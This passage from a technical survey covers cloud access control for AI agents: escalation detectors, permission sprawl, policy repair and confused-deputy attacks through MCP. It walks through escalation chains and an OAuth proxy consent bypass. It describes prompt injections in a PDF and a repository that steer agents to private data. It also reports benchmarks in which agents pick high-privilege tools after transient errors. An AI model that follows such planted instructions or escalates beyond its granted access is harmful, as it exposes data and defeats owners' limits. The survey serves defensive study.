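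In 2025 IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer was an internal Amazon service. Its uses include listing every principal that can access sensitive customer data and checking proposed organisation-wide policies before they take effect. With such a tool, the invoice agent's owner could check whether any read outside `finance/invoices/` would succeed under all the policies together, and would find the colleague's rule about contracts.

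### Payroll by way of another role

Suppose some suppliers send scanned invoices, which the agent cannot read directly. The company has a small cloud program, or function, called `scan-to-text` that fetches a named file and returns its text. The personnel department also uses it for payslips, so the function runs under a role called `document-reader`, which can read everything in `finance/`. Because the agent needs to start the function, the owner adds that permission to both the agent's role and the upper bound.

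```
invoice-agent  —starts→  scan-to-text  —runs as→  document-reader  —reads→  finance/payroll/march.csv
```

The agent can start the function with the name of a payroll file and receive the contents, even though the role's policy stays within its bound and the agent's effective permissions still exclude payroll. The deny rule on the agent's role has no effect because the file store receives the request from `document-reader`, which is allowed to read the file.

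The diagram is a small permission graph. Its nodes are principals, programs and resources, and its arrows show what one node can do to or through another. Following the arrows from `invoice-agent` shows what the agent can reach, but it may overestimate this. If we assume that the arrow to `document-reader` gives the agent all of that role's permissions, we would conclude that the agent could delete files if the role could, even though `scan-to-text` only reads them. That conclusion would be correct if the agent could also change the code of `scan-to-text`.

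Attackers have used such chains. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, take their main example from the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In their account, the attacker controlled a cloud machine whose role could take on a second role that could read the bank's storage.

Some permissions let their holder change the graph. Shevrin and Margalit describe an account in which the role `dept2/Admin` can manage every role whose name begins with `dept2/`, except itself. A storage bucket called `classified` has a policy that admits only roles whose names begin with `dept1/`. `dept2/Admin` can't read the bucket or change its own permissions, but it can create a new `dept2/` role, give it broad storage permissions and assume it. As the new role, it can delete the bucket's policy and then read the files. The initial graph contained no path to the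 files because the role that completes the path didn't exist yet.

### A question without a general answer

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether O'Hara could ever access a file, including by changing the rules. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) stated this kind of question mathematically and proved that no algorithm can answer it in general.

In their model, access rights form a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. A cell lists the rights that a subject has to an object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. This one lets a file's owner share it with a friend:

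```
command confer-read (owner, friend, file)
    if    own is in (owner, file)
    then  enter read into (friend, file)
```

A table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't have it before. Almost every useful system is unsafe by this definition, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. For example, an administrator can always give the invoice agent access to payroll, so the analysis leaves the administrator out and checks whether the agent could get that access without the administrator's help.

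The proof of undecidability shows that the table can simulate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has to itself. Another right marks the cell the machine is reading and records the machine's current state. Commands carry out the machine's moves by deleting and adding these rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

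In this imitation, the right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible. Harrison and colleagues also show that safety is undecidable for one particular set of commands, so even a separate algorithm for each system would not solve the problem.

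Restricting the commands can make the question decidable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| no command deletes or destroys anything | no |
| each command performs only one operation | yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
| no command creates a subject or object | yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

The result in the second row dates from 1978 and appears in Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. It shows that the question remains undecidable even if permissions are never removed, as long as commands can still create subjects. With one operation per command, no command can both create a subject and give it rights. This prevents building the tape and limits how long the shortest route to a leak can be. It also rules out ordinary features, such as creating a file and becoming its owner in one step.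 Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in the proof that the one-operation case is in NP.

Another approach is to study one well-chosen system. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

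Real cloud accounts can hold only a limited number of roles, so in principle a program could examine every configuration that an agent could bring about. Harrison and colleagues point out that such a limit makes safety decidable but still hard to decide. Even PSPACE-complete problems can be solved quickly in practice, as Zelkova's comparisons are. But analysts need to simplify their model of the cloud before they can feasibly search through its possible changes, and the simplification determines what they can conclude if the search finds nothing.

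### Following permissions until nothing changes

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those originally granted. To find such escalations, Hu and Khurshid, whose paper was revised in 2026, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for ways in which permissions can pass from one entity to another. They found five:

- asking the access system to grant a permission directly
- using another entity to request the grant
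- inheriting permissions, for example by joining a group
- running code under another entity's role
- creating or resetting another entity's credentials

The TAC detector uses 219 templates that group the relevant operations. Each template describes how an entity of one type can pass its permissions to an entity of another type, and lists the operations that do this. TAC uses the templates to draw a graph in which each arrow is either on or off. Permissions flow along the arrows that are on until nothing changes. If the suspect entity now has a permission that can switch on another arrow, TAC switches that arrow on and lets the permissions flow again. It reports an escalation if the target permission reaches the suspect. The process always ends because the graph has finitely many permissions and they only accumulate, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

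TAC found the escalation in all 533 test cases. Three existing tools missed 12% to 26% of the 500 synthetic cases, and 29% to 39% of the 31 cases in IAM Vulnerable, a public benchmark. All three missed both cases from real companies, which involved paths of five or more steps. The larger of these two configurations had 251 entities and 27,939 connections, and TAC analysed it within 40 seconds.

The perfect score is limited evidence. A language model generated the synthetic cases from the same AWS documentation and earlier studies that Hu and Khurshid had used for their templates, so the cases were unlikely to contain a route that the templates lacked. Every test case also contained an escalation, so the tests could not measure false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that TAC produces none, because it backs each report with a specific path. The most independent evidence of an advantage over the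 older tools comes from only the two company cases.

Some companies prefer not to show their whole configuration to an outside auditor. A second version of TAC therefore starts from a partial configuration and queries the company about details such as whether a certain role has a certain permission. The company may decline to answer. With up to 100 queries per case, this version missed 27% of the synthetic escalations. It found both company cases within 60 queries.

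A simpler precaution is to give an agent's role none of the permissions that can switch on an arrow. The agent then cannot extend its authority by any route in the templates. A solver can check this from the agent's effective permissions, without searching through chains of roles. The invoice agent fails this check if starting functions counts as a permission that can switch on an arrow. Its owner could then set up a second copy of `scan-to-text` that runs under a role limited to `finance/invoices/`, and check that role too.

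### Searching for a sequence of moves

The assumption that permissions only accumulate fits poorly with an attack like the one on `classified`, which requires deleting a policy. An attacker may also have to give up one permission to gain another, for example by attaching a policy that contains both allow and deny rules. Shevrin and Margalit therefore use model checking, which explores the states a system can pass through.

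The model records the organisation's resources and policies, the credentials the attacker holds, and the effect of each relevant AWS operation. A solver looks for an attack of one step, then of two, and so on. If it finds an attack, the values that satisfy the formula give the attacker's moves.

Two simplifications keep the model finite. It treats any policy that the attacker rewrites as allowing whatever the attacker wants, so it doesn't have to represent the new text. It also limits the number of resources that the attacker can create, which removes the unlimited supply of new subjects on which the undecidability proof depends. Where a rule has a condition that the model doesn't cover, such as a network address, the model uses the value that favours the attacker. Some of the attacks it reports may therefore be impossible in practice.

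Shevrin and Margalit planted attacks of one to five steps in accounts with 200 to 700 resources, and the search found each in 4 to 38 seconds. Searches across accounts took longer. A two-step attack took 26 seconds to find among five accounts, 63 among ten and 389 among eighty. The abstract's figure of under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts" is therefore too optimistic for searches of this kind. These times depend on translating all text comparisons into true-or-false variables beforehand. When the solver processed strings directly, many searches hit the 20-minute limit.

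A security team at a large financial institution then used the tool on policies that were not yet in production. Of the team's 141 queries, 99 found at least one attack. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, somebody had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing the account numbers, so a deny rule applied to a role in the wrong account.

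The other 42 queries found no attack within ten steps, but a longer attack could still exist. Model checkers can sometimes prove that no attack of any length exists, but Shevrin and Margalit left out that kind of proof to focus on finding attacks. For the invoice agent, an empty result from this search would therefore be a weaker guarantee than Zelkova's proof about a single policy.

*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) treats the search as a planning problem. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, which here is an attack such as deleting data or copying it to a public place. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, whereas TAC's can be solved in polynomial time. The difference is probably because the *CloudLens* planner looks for the shortest plan and lets each identity take on only one role per plan, so choosing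 one role rules out the others. In TAC's graph, gaining a permission never rules out another route.

In the configurations of 14 companies, the planner found 507 users without administrator rights whose accounts would let an intruder carry out at least one type of attack. This number somewhat overstates the danger, because many of the users at one company could copy data from a store of synthetic records that developers were meant to use. The planner sometimes ran out of memory, so Kazdagli and colleagues had to divide large accounts into parts. They also left out less common services, which excluded 12 of the 31 cases in IAM Vulnerable. The planner found the other 19.

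Most of the attacks in these two studies were short. About 60% of those at the financial institution took a single step, and some of these involved principals who were supposed to have the access. Most of the planner's paths had two or three actions, one of which was choosing the user to take over. A review of effective permissions would therefore have revealed many of the problems. Longer chains are rarer, but a person reading the policies is most likely to miss them.

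### Checking at the scale of a cloud provider

Amazon looks for dangerous combinations in its own services before launching them. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes its tool for this, Security Invariants. The tool takes a snapshot of all the resources in a set of accounts and turns it into a graph, with arrows showing access. It uses Zelkova to work out where the arrows go by checking, for example, whether one role's policies let it take on another role. A second program then searches the graph for patterns that break a security rule.

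In one such pattern, a role can take on a second role, and through it a third, which can attach new policies to the first. Each permission might be reasonable on its own, but together they let the first role give itself administrator rights.

Dividing the work in this way keeps the solver's questions small, because each concerns one possible arrow, and ordinary graph search handles everything else. The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours by running many tasks in parallel, and the time per task grows roughly in proportion to its number of resources. One large task, with about 457,000 resources, still took more than 12 hours, so a check of this size could not run before each of an agent's tool calls.

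The engineers responsible for the services marked 7.0% of the findings as not useful. In most of these cases, another safeguard already covered the risk, and only 0.1% of all findings were outright errors. Xu and colleagues don't report how many dangerous combinations the tool missed. The tool's checks, about 130 of them, look for patterns that someone has written down, so a clean report means only that none of those patterns is present.

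### Information that moves without new permissions

An agent can also get information without gaining new permissions. Suppose the personnel department has an agent that can read payroll and save notes under `finance/invoices/`. If that agent saves a summary of salaries there, the invoice agent can read it. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, so a search for privilege escalation would find nothing.

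*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* deals with the same problem for connected devices such as locks and sensors. These devices communicate by publishing messages on named topics and subscribing to them. Each device identifies itself with a certificate, and policies attached to the certificate determine which topics the device may use. For every pair of certificates, a solver checks whether one may publish on any topic from which the other may receive. If so, a tool called IoT:Poker adds a connection to a graph, from the first certificate's devices to the second's. Information can get from one device to another if a search of the graph finds a path between them in that direction.

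The method comes with a proof that the graph contains a path between two devices exactly when the modelled policies permit a flow between them. It treats the devices as black boxes and assumes that each may do anything its policies allow. AWS recommends assuming the same of AI agents.

In a test configuration for a smart building, the policies were meant to keep information from a first-floor door lock within that floor's access system. IoT:Poker found that the information could flow from the lock to a presence sensor and then to a light bulb on the second floor. The fault was in the light bulbs' policy, which gives each bulb access to a topic whose name includes the bulb's own name. Devices choose their own names, so a compromised bulb could use a wildcard as its name and receive messages meant for other bulbs.

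IoT:Poker built the graph in less than 64 seconds for a simulated network whose devices were assigned 258 policies from real manufacturers. It then answered 1,000 questions about paths in under a tenth of a second. For about 90% of the certificate pairs, a simplified formula was enough to show that the two certificates had no topic in common.

For the two finance agents, the corresponding question is whether one may write a file that the other may read. Zelkova's formulas could express this question for a single pair of roles. IoT:Poker covers only device policies and omits temporary credentials, which every cloud role uses, so it would need substantial changes before it could analyse agents.

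## Permission sprawl and how to measure it

The invoice agent could read the bank loan because its role included a permission that the job never required. Organisations easily accumulate permissions beyond those needed, and this growth is called permission sprawl. A developer who cannot work out which permissions a program needs may give it administrator rights to get it running and never narrow them. The permissions then remain after the job changes or ends.

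### Granted, used and needed

Measuring sprawl involves three sets of requests:

- *Granted* (*G*) contains the requests that a principal's policies allow.
- *Used* (*U*) contains the requests that the principal made successfully in some period.
- *Needed* (*N*) contains the requests that its job requires.

The excess is *G − N*, the permissions an agent has been granted minus those it needs. An analyser can work out *G* from the policies, and the cloud provider's logs record *U*, the permissions the agent has used. No system records *N*, so many measurements and remedies use *U* instead and treat *G − U* as the excess.

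Suppose the invoice agent's owner reviews the last 60 days of logs. The agent also compares new invoices with last year's at the end of each quarter, but no quarter ended during those 60 days. Also during that time, a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF made the agent open the bank loan.

| File | Granted | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `finance/invoices/2026/1042.pdf` | yes | yes | yes |
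| `finance/invoices/2025/0931.pdf` | yes | no | yes |
| `finance/contracts/bank-loan.pdf` | yes | yes | no |
| `finance/tax/2025.pdf` | yes | no | no |

If the owner removes every unused permission, the agent loses access to the 2025 invoices, and the next quarterly audit fails. The agent keeps access to the bank loan because the log entry for the loan looks like any other. A full year of logs would include the audits, so the agent would keep access to the invoices, but it would keep access to the loan too.

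The same substitution appears in research on tightening policies. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privileges as requests that a policy permits but no current business use needs. However, its method looks for them only among requests missing from the log. This assumes that the job needed everything the principal did, which is false for the bank loan.

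### How common the excess is

Microsoft reported in March 2023 that identities across several clouds used only 1% of the permissions they were granted, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite in their paper on elastic least privilege. Microsoft had an interest in this result, because it sells identity software and published the figure in a post about that software's new features. Some of the unused permissions may still be needed for emergencies or yearly tasks. But even if these identities needed ten times as many permissions as they used, 90% of their permissions would still be excess.

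Another widely cited figure comes from GitHub *workflows*, scripts that build, test or publish code when somebody changes it. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows and classed 99.8% as over-privileged. That is the share that kept GitHub's default at the time, which let a workflow change its repository's code unless its author set a `permissions` field. Only about 900 workflows had one.

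Koishybayev and colleagues plausibly argue that most workflows have no reason to change code, but the figure does not come from checking what each workflow needed. They also chose repositories where GitHub's automated account had been active, so some of those workflows probably needed to write something, if only a comment. In a different sample, *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no `permissions` field in 71.2% of workflows. This suggests that more workflow authors now set the field, though workflows that set it can still have too much access.

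*Granite* (2025) tries to measure more directly which permissions are needed. It looks up in a catalogue the permissions required by each step of 12,915 jobs from 500 popular workflows. It applies least privilege to each step, so a job counts as over-privileged if one of its steps has a permission that only another step needs. Because the method depends on the catalogue, the study had to leave out components that the catalogue did not cover.

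An agent's excess permissions also depend on the task and on what is counted. The coding assistant with the older GitHub token needs only two of its 40 or so tools to summarise one repository's issues, an excess of 95%. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the user has 50 repositories. If every tool works on every repository, the assistant has 2,000 combinations of tool and repository and needs only two, an excess of 99.9%. Attackers can exploit this excess. In one case, an instruction planted in a public repository reportedly led an agent to publish its user's private code.

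### Agents that choose powerful tools

Excess permissions would be less of a problem if agents didn't use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools that can each complete it, three standard and three with higher privileges. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A standard tool does this through the personnel system, with the usual checks and notifications. A high-privilege tool skips these by writing directly to the database.

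Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient, so no agent had to use a powerful one. To see how agents handle setbacks, the benchmark makes standard tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and it fails the scenario if it uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one.

Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Failure rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. All 11 are older than today's strongest models. Setbacks made a large difference. In five scenarios, GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool. In 13, it switched to one after trying one standard tool, and in 35, it switched after trying two.

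General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One training method cut a model's score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, the same method raised that rate from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

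An easier remedy might be to tell agents how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. In the first, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. In the second, the agent was instructed to follow least privilege and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try another at the same level before escalating. The third combined the label and the instruction. The other two were controls. One added nothing, and the other added labels that gave only a typical response time, to test whether any extra text would change the agents' choices.

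The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, were:

| Added information | Powerful tool before trying all standard tools | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

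The labels halved the rate in the first column, the benchmark's own measure, but hardly changed the second. With labels, the agent often tried each standard tool once and then turned to a powerful one. The benchmark does not count this as a failure, although in this study every standard tool would have worked on the second call. The two measures also differ in the benchmark's other results. Without any added information, Kimi K2.5 failed 18.0% of scenarios by the official measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

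The labels reduced early use of powerful tools on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never used them early even without labels. Response times did not reduce early use on any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered. The instruction and labels together raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often called tools that did not exist after an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This behavior is safe, but the model completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

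These labels were unusually good because the costs separated standard from powerful tools in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, however, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were random. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels alongside enforcement, since they are easy to add but an agent can ignore them.

Both studies are also relevant to using logs to measure which permissions an agent needs. If an agent switches to an administrator's tool because a server is briefly down, the logs will record that use. A review that keeps every used permission will then keep access to that tool, even though retrying the standard tool would have been enough.

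### Counting the requests a policy allows

An analyst needs a number to track sprawl or compare two remedies. One candidate is the number of requests a policy allows, which is the number of ways to make its formula true. Logicians call this calculation *model counting*. Here, a "model" is a set of values that satisfies a formula, not a language model.

Suppose the company's file store holds 1,200 invoices, 60 payroll files, 40 contracts and 100 tax files. The invoice agent's original role allows it to read everything except payroll:

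```
original role:    1,200 + 40 + 100  =  1,340 requests
needed:                                1,200 requests
excess:                                  140 requests, or about 10%
```

The formula, however, covers every possible file name, whether or not the file exists. There are infinitely many such names, so the analyst has to limit their length. If names have exactly 30 characters from an alphabet of 64, the prefix `finance/` fixes eight characters and leaves 22 free, which gives 64²² names. The prefix `finance/invoices/` leaves only 13 free, which gives 64¹³. Excluding payroll barely changes the first number. By this count, the original role allows about 18 quadrillion times as many names as the corrected one, although the correction removes access to only 140 existing files.

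Counting works better for network addresses because there are finitely many. An analyst may also want to count addresses rather than whole requests. For example, a rule that allows two actions on one file from 65,536 addresses allows 131,072 requests, twice the number of addresses. Counting the possible values of one variable is called *projective model counting*. D'Antoni and colleagues use it to test whether a policy is public, and the test takes a single solver call.

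A count gives every request the same weight, so it does not measure harm. Removing access to the 100 tax files lowers the invoice agent's excess by 100, while removing access to the bank loan lowers it by one. Letting the agent attach one administrator policy to its own role would add only one request to the count, but the agent could then reach everything in the account. A role that can read only the 60 payroll files has a far lower count than the corrected role, but an attacker could do more damage with it.

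Weights can correct some of this. Parkinson and colleagues suggest counting a read as 1, a write as 3 and an administrative change as 9, though they acknowledge the absolute values are arbitrary. Reading the bank loan would still count the same as reading an invoice. They deal with confidentiality separately, by labelling sensitive data.

### Removing what the logs do not show

The most direct remedy for sprawl is to grant a principal only the permissions it has used. AWS's *Dynamically generate an IAM policy with IAM Access Analyzer* describes a system that uses logs to identify the actions and services a user or role has used, then generates a policy from them. The principal first has to run with broad permissions to produce the logs. A policy based on actions alone would not help the invoice agent's owner, because the agent uses the same action to read an invoice and the bank loan.

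Restricter, the tool built by Wu and colleagues, looks for conditions that the logged requests have in common. It works on Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. In their example, a conference lets every reviewer read every paper, but the logged requests are all from reviewers reading papers in their own field. Restricter picks a request that the rule allows but the log does not contain, such as a cryptography reviewer reading a usability paper. A solver then looks for a condition that denies this request but allows everything in the log. In this case, the condition is that the reviewer's field must match the paper's, and Restricter adds it to the rule.

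In two case studies, Wu and colleagues deliberately loosened eight access rules. Restricter tightened six of them with suitable general conditions and removed some of the excess access from the other two. A general condition allows a reviewer to open a new paper in the right field, which a list of past requests would not.

### Repairing a policy with guarantees

A log does not determine a single best policy, because any permission unused in the log could be kept or removed. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) settles the choice with three requirements. The new policy must be *readable*, meaning it keeps the structure of the original and changes only values within it. It must be *sound*, meaning it allows every logged request and nothing that the original did not allow. It must also be *tight*, meaning no other readable and sound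 policy allows less.

Their example is an instructor, Emma, who gives teaching assistants broad access to a storage bucket called `plclass` and holds a practice run before the term starts. Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, then uses the log to narrow her policy:

| Purpose | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| downloading | any `Get` action in `plclass/` | `GetObject` in `plclass/fall/` |
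| uploading | any `Put` action in `plclass/` | `PutObject` in `plclass/fall/grade/` |
| encryption | any action, any key, any address | `Encrypt` and `Decrypt`, one key, addresses in `10.226.0.0/16` |

The network addresses show how the log determines the result. The log contains three:

```
10.226.204.212
10.226.211.100
10.226.104.212
```

The first two fit in a block of 8,192 addresses, but the third lies outside it. The smallest block that contains all three is `10.226.0.0/16`, which has 65,536 addresses, whereas the original rule allowed all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses.

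The same idea works for the whole policy because the readable policies form a *lattice*. Any two of them have a narrowest readable policy that covers both. The tool can therefore widen the policy just enough to include each logged request, and the result is provably the tightest readable policy that covers the log. Without the readability requirement, the tightest policy would allow only the exact requests in the log, and an assistant could not open a submission with a new file name.

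D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on AWS roles and their logs. It repaired each policy in less than a minute and removed up to 99% of the allowed actions. The repaired policies also allowed every request in a part of the log withheld from the tool. This is good evidence that repair rarely interrupts ordinary work, but weaker evidence about rare tasks, which may appear in neither part of the log.

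Soundness means that the repaired policy still allows every request in the log, but these may differ from the requests the job needs. If the log contains only requests for invoices from 2026, a repair like Emma's would narrow the invoice agent's role to `finance/invoices/2026/*` and break the quarterly audit. If the log also contains one read of the bank loan, even an injected one, the narrowest folder that covers all the requests is `finance/`, and the allow rule would stay as wide as it was before the repair.

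D'Antoni and colleagues assume that logs contain no malicious requests, and point out that developers often run programs in a trial mode before releasing them. The invoice agent's owner could do the same with invoices that the company wrote itself, but the agent might behave differently with real ones. If the owner notices that the agent read the loan, an extension of the method can take a list of unwanted requests and find the most permissive readable policy that blocks them.

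### Deriving a policy from source code

IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool that AWS released in 2025, uses a program's source code to work out which permissions the program needs, before it has run. The paper *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps.

The tool first finds the calls to AWS in the code. Of the 14,283 names for AWS operations, 1,257 belong to more than one service, so the tool uses clues such as a call's parameters to identify the service. It then looks up the permissions each call requires, including those for calls that one AWS service makes to another on the program's behalf. For example, a program that uploads a file to an encrypted bucket needs permission to generate an encryption key, even if encryption doesn't appear in its code. Finally, the tool writes the policy and records the line of code that requires each permission.

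In tests, the policies were sufficient for nine of ten small programs, each written in four languages. The tenth failed because the tool's list of calls between services lacked an entry, which Filieri and colleagues have since added. The policies also worked for 11 of 12 components of a larger chatbot; the other called AWS through a helper library that the tool does not recognise.

To measure excess, Filieri and colleagues found a minimal policy for each small program by removing actions until removing any more would break the program. Autopilot's policies allowed on average 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimal policy, depending on the programming language. Even the best selection of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many. Policies written by Claude Opus 4.6 allowed only about 1.45 times as many, but they were less dependable. Between 19% and 90% of them worked, depending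 on the prompt and on what other files the model was given.

According to the paper's abstract, Autopilot's policies for the chatbot grant about 60% fewer permissions than the developers' own. But the paper's detailed results show a reduction of about 37% across the 12 components, from 937 actions in the developers' policies to 586 in Autopilot's.

These figures count only actions, because the number of possible resources has no limit, so they don't reflect Autopilot's main weakness, which is its use of wildcards for resources. Programs often receive the names of files and buckets while they run, and Autopilot puts a wildcard in place of those names. The invoice agent's file tool, for example, contains a read call that takes the file name as an argument. Autopilot would find the right action but allow it on every file in every bucket, which is broader access than the faulty role grants. AWS's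 *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) announced a version that can use Terraform files, in which engineers declare their cloud resources, to make its policies less permissive. Such files might identify the invoice agent's bucket, but they would not specify which folders the agent should read.

### When the agent writes its calls at run time

Autopilot can still analyse the source code of an agent with a fixed set of tools. The resulting policy can limit the agent to the actions that its tools contain, whichever tools the model chooses, but not to particular files, because the model supplies the file names at run time.

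If the agent has a shell or can write and run its own programs, the calls do not exist until it writes them. Its owner could run Autopilot on each new script before it runs, and AWS already offers the tool to coding agents through MCP. But if the system grants whatever permissions a script needs, an attack through an injected instruction can still succeed. The agent might write a script that opens the bank loan, and Autopilot would correctly report that the script needs permission to read files.

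Logs are also a weaker guide to the access an agent needs than to the access an ordinary program needs, since the same instruction can lead an agent to make different calls from one day to the next. The tool-selection studies found that a brief server error can be enough to change an agent's choice. A policy based on past calls may therefore block a sensible new approach or preserve access that the agent used only because something had failed.

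Policy repair guarantees that the repaired policy never allows more than the original, however the agent behaves. The owner's upper and lower bounds don't depend on the agent either, because a person sets them based on the job. The owner can therefore use logs and source code to suggest a narrower role, then check each suggestion against both bounds. Each of the two faulty repairs of the invoice agent's role would fail one of these checks.

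## Confused deputy attacks through tools

A role that passes both of the owner's checks gives the agent the access its job requires, but the person instructing the agent may be entitled to much less. The agent is a confused deputy if it uses its own authority to do something that this person is not entitled to have done.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about language features in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging output.

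The company's billing records were in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler had a licence for SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access there. It could refuse `(SYSX)BILL` by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler for each new one. The code that saved debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

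The compiler was vulnerable because it had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let programs do this. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, so an attempt to open `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not extend easily to resources other than files.

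### What counts as a confused deputy

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a confused deputy by four conditions. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*), meaning permission to perform operation *o* on resource *r*. *U* is the user and *D* is the deputy:

```
1.  (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)      the user lacks the privilege
2.  (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)      the deputy has it
3.  U sends D a request
4.  as a consequence, D performs o on r
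```

Taken literally, these conditions also cover the compiler writing to its statistics file, `(SYSX)STAT`. The user isn't allowed to write to that file but the compiler is, and it does so because the user ran it. Gallo therefore adds that the request must designate the target, and that the user must not be entitled to *cause* the action. These additions exclude the statistics file, which no user chose and which the compiler writes to as part of its own housekeeping.

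Being entitled to cause an action is different from having permission to perform it. A shop's customer cannot move money between banks but is entitled to cause a payment. The payment gateway that moves the money acts as a legitimate delegate.

Credential theft is a separate problem, because a thief who copies the invoice agent's key can make requests without involving the agent. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists token theft and confused deputies separately. Replacing a stolen key locks out the thief but does not help against a confused deputy, which would use the new key in the same way.

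An agent that deletes production data after mistaking it for temporary files is not a confused deputy either, because no requester directed it to that data. Narrower permissions limit the damage in all these cases, but comparing the agent's permissions with a requester's is useful only when there is a requester.

### A proxy with one identity for many clients

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to their account at another service without sharing a password. The application, or *client*, has an identity at that service, and the user approves the client on a consent screen.

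The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an MCP proxy can undermine user consent. The proxy connects many clients to one outside service, such as a cloud drive, and uses a single OAuth identity for all of them. Once a user has approved that identity, the service sets a cookie in the user's browser and skips the consent screen on later requests.

Suppose an attacker registers a new client with the proxy and persuades the user to open a link that starts a login for that client. The drive finds the cookie for the proxy's identity, so it does not ask the user for consent. The attacker's client receives an authorization code, which it can exchange for a valid token issued by the proxy. With that token, the attacker can access the user's files through the proxy.

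The attack is possible when the proxy has one fixed identity, the proxy lets clients register themselves, the drive remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy does not obtain its own consent for each client. To remove the last condition, the guidance requires proxies to record which clients each user has approved and, before contacting the drive, to show a screen that names the new client and the address that will receive the code. The protocol version of 28 July 2026 also deprecated this form of self-registration, although some proxies still support it.

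Analysing the drive's access policy would not reveal this fault, because every client behind the proxy reaches the drive under the same identity. The formula therefore has the same value of *p* for the user's client and the attacker's.

### Servers that keep the first user's login

Some MCP servers ask a user to log in to a service such as Slack, keep the authorization, and then accept tool calls from anyone who can reach them. Slack checks only the server's credential, so it cannot tell who made the call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) names this fault *caller identity confusion* and measures how common it is.

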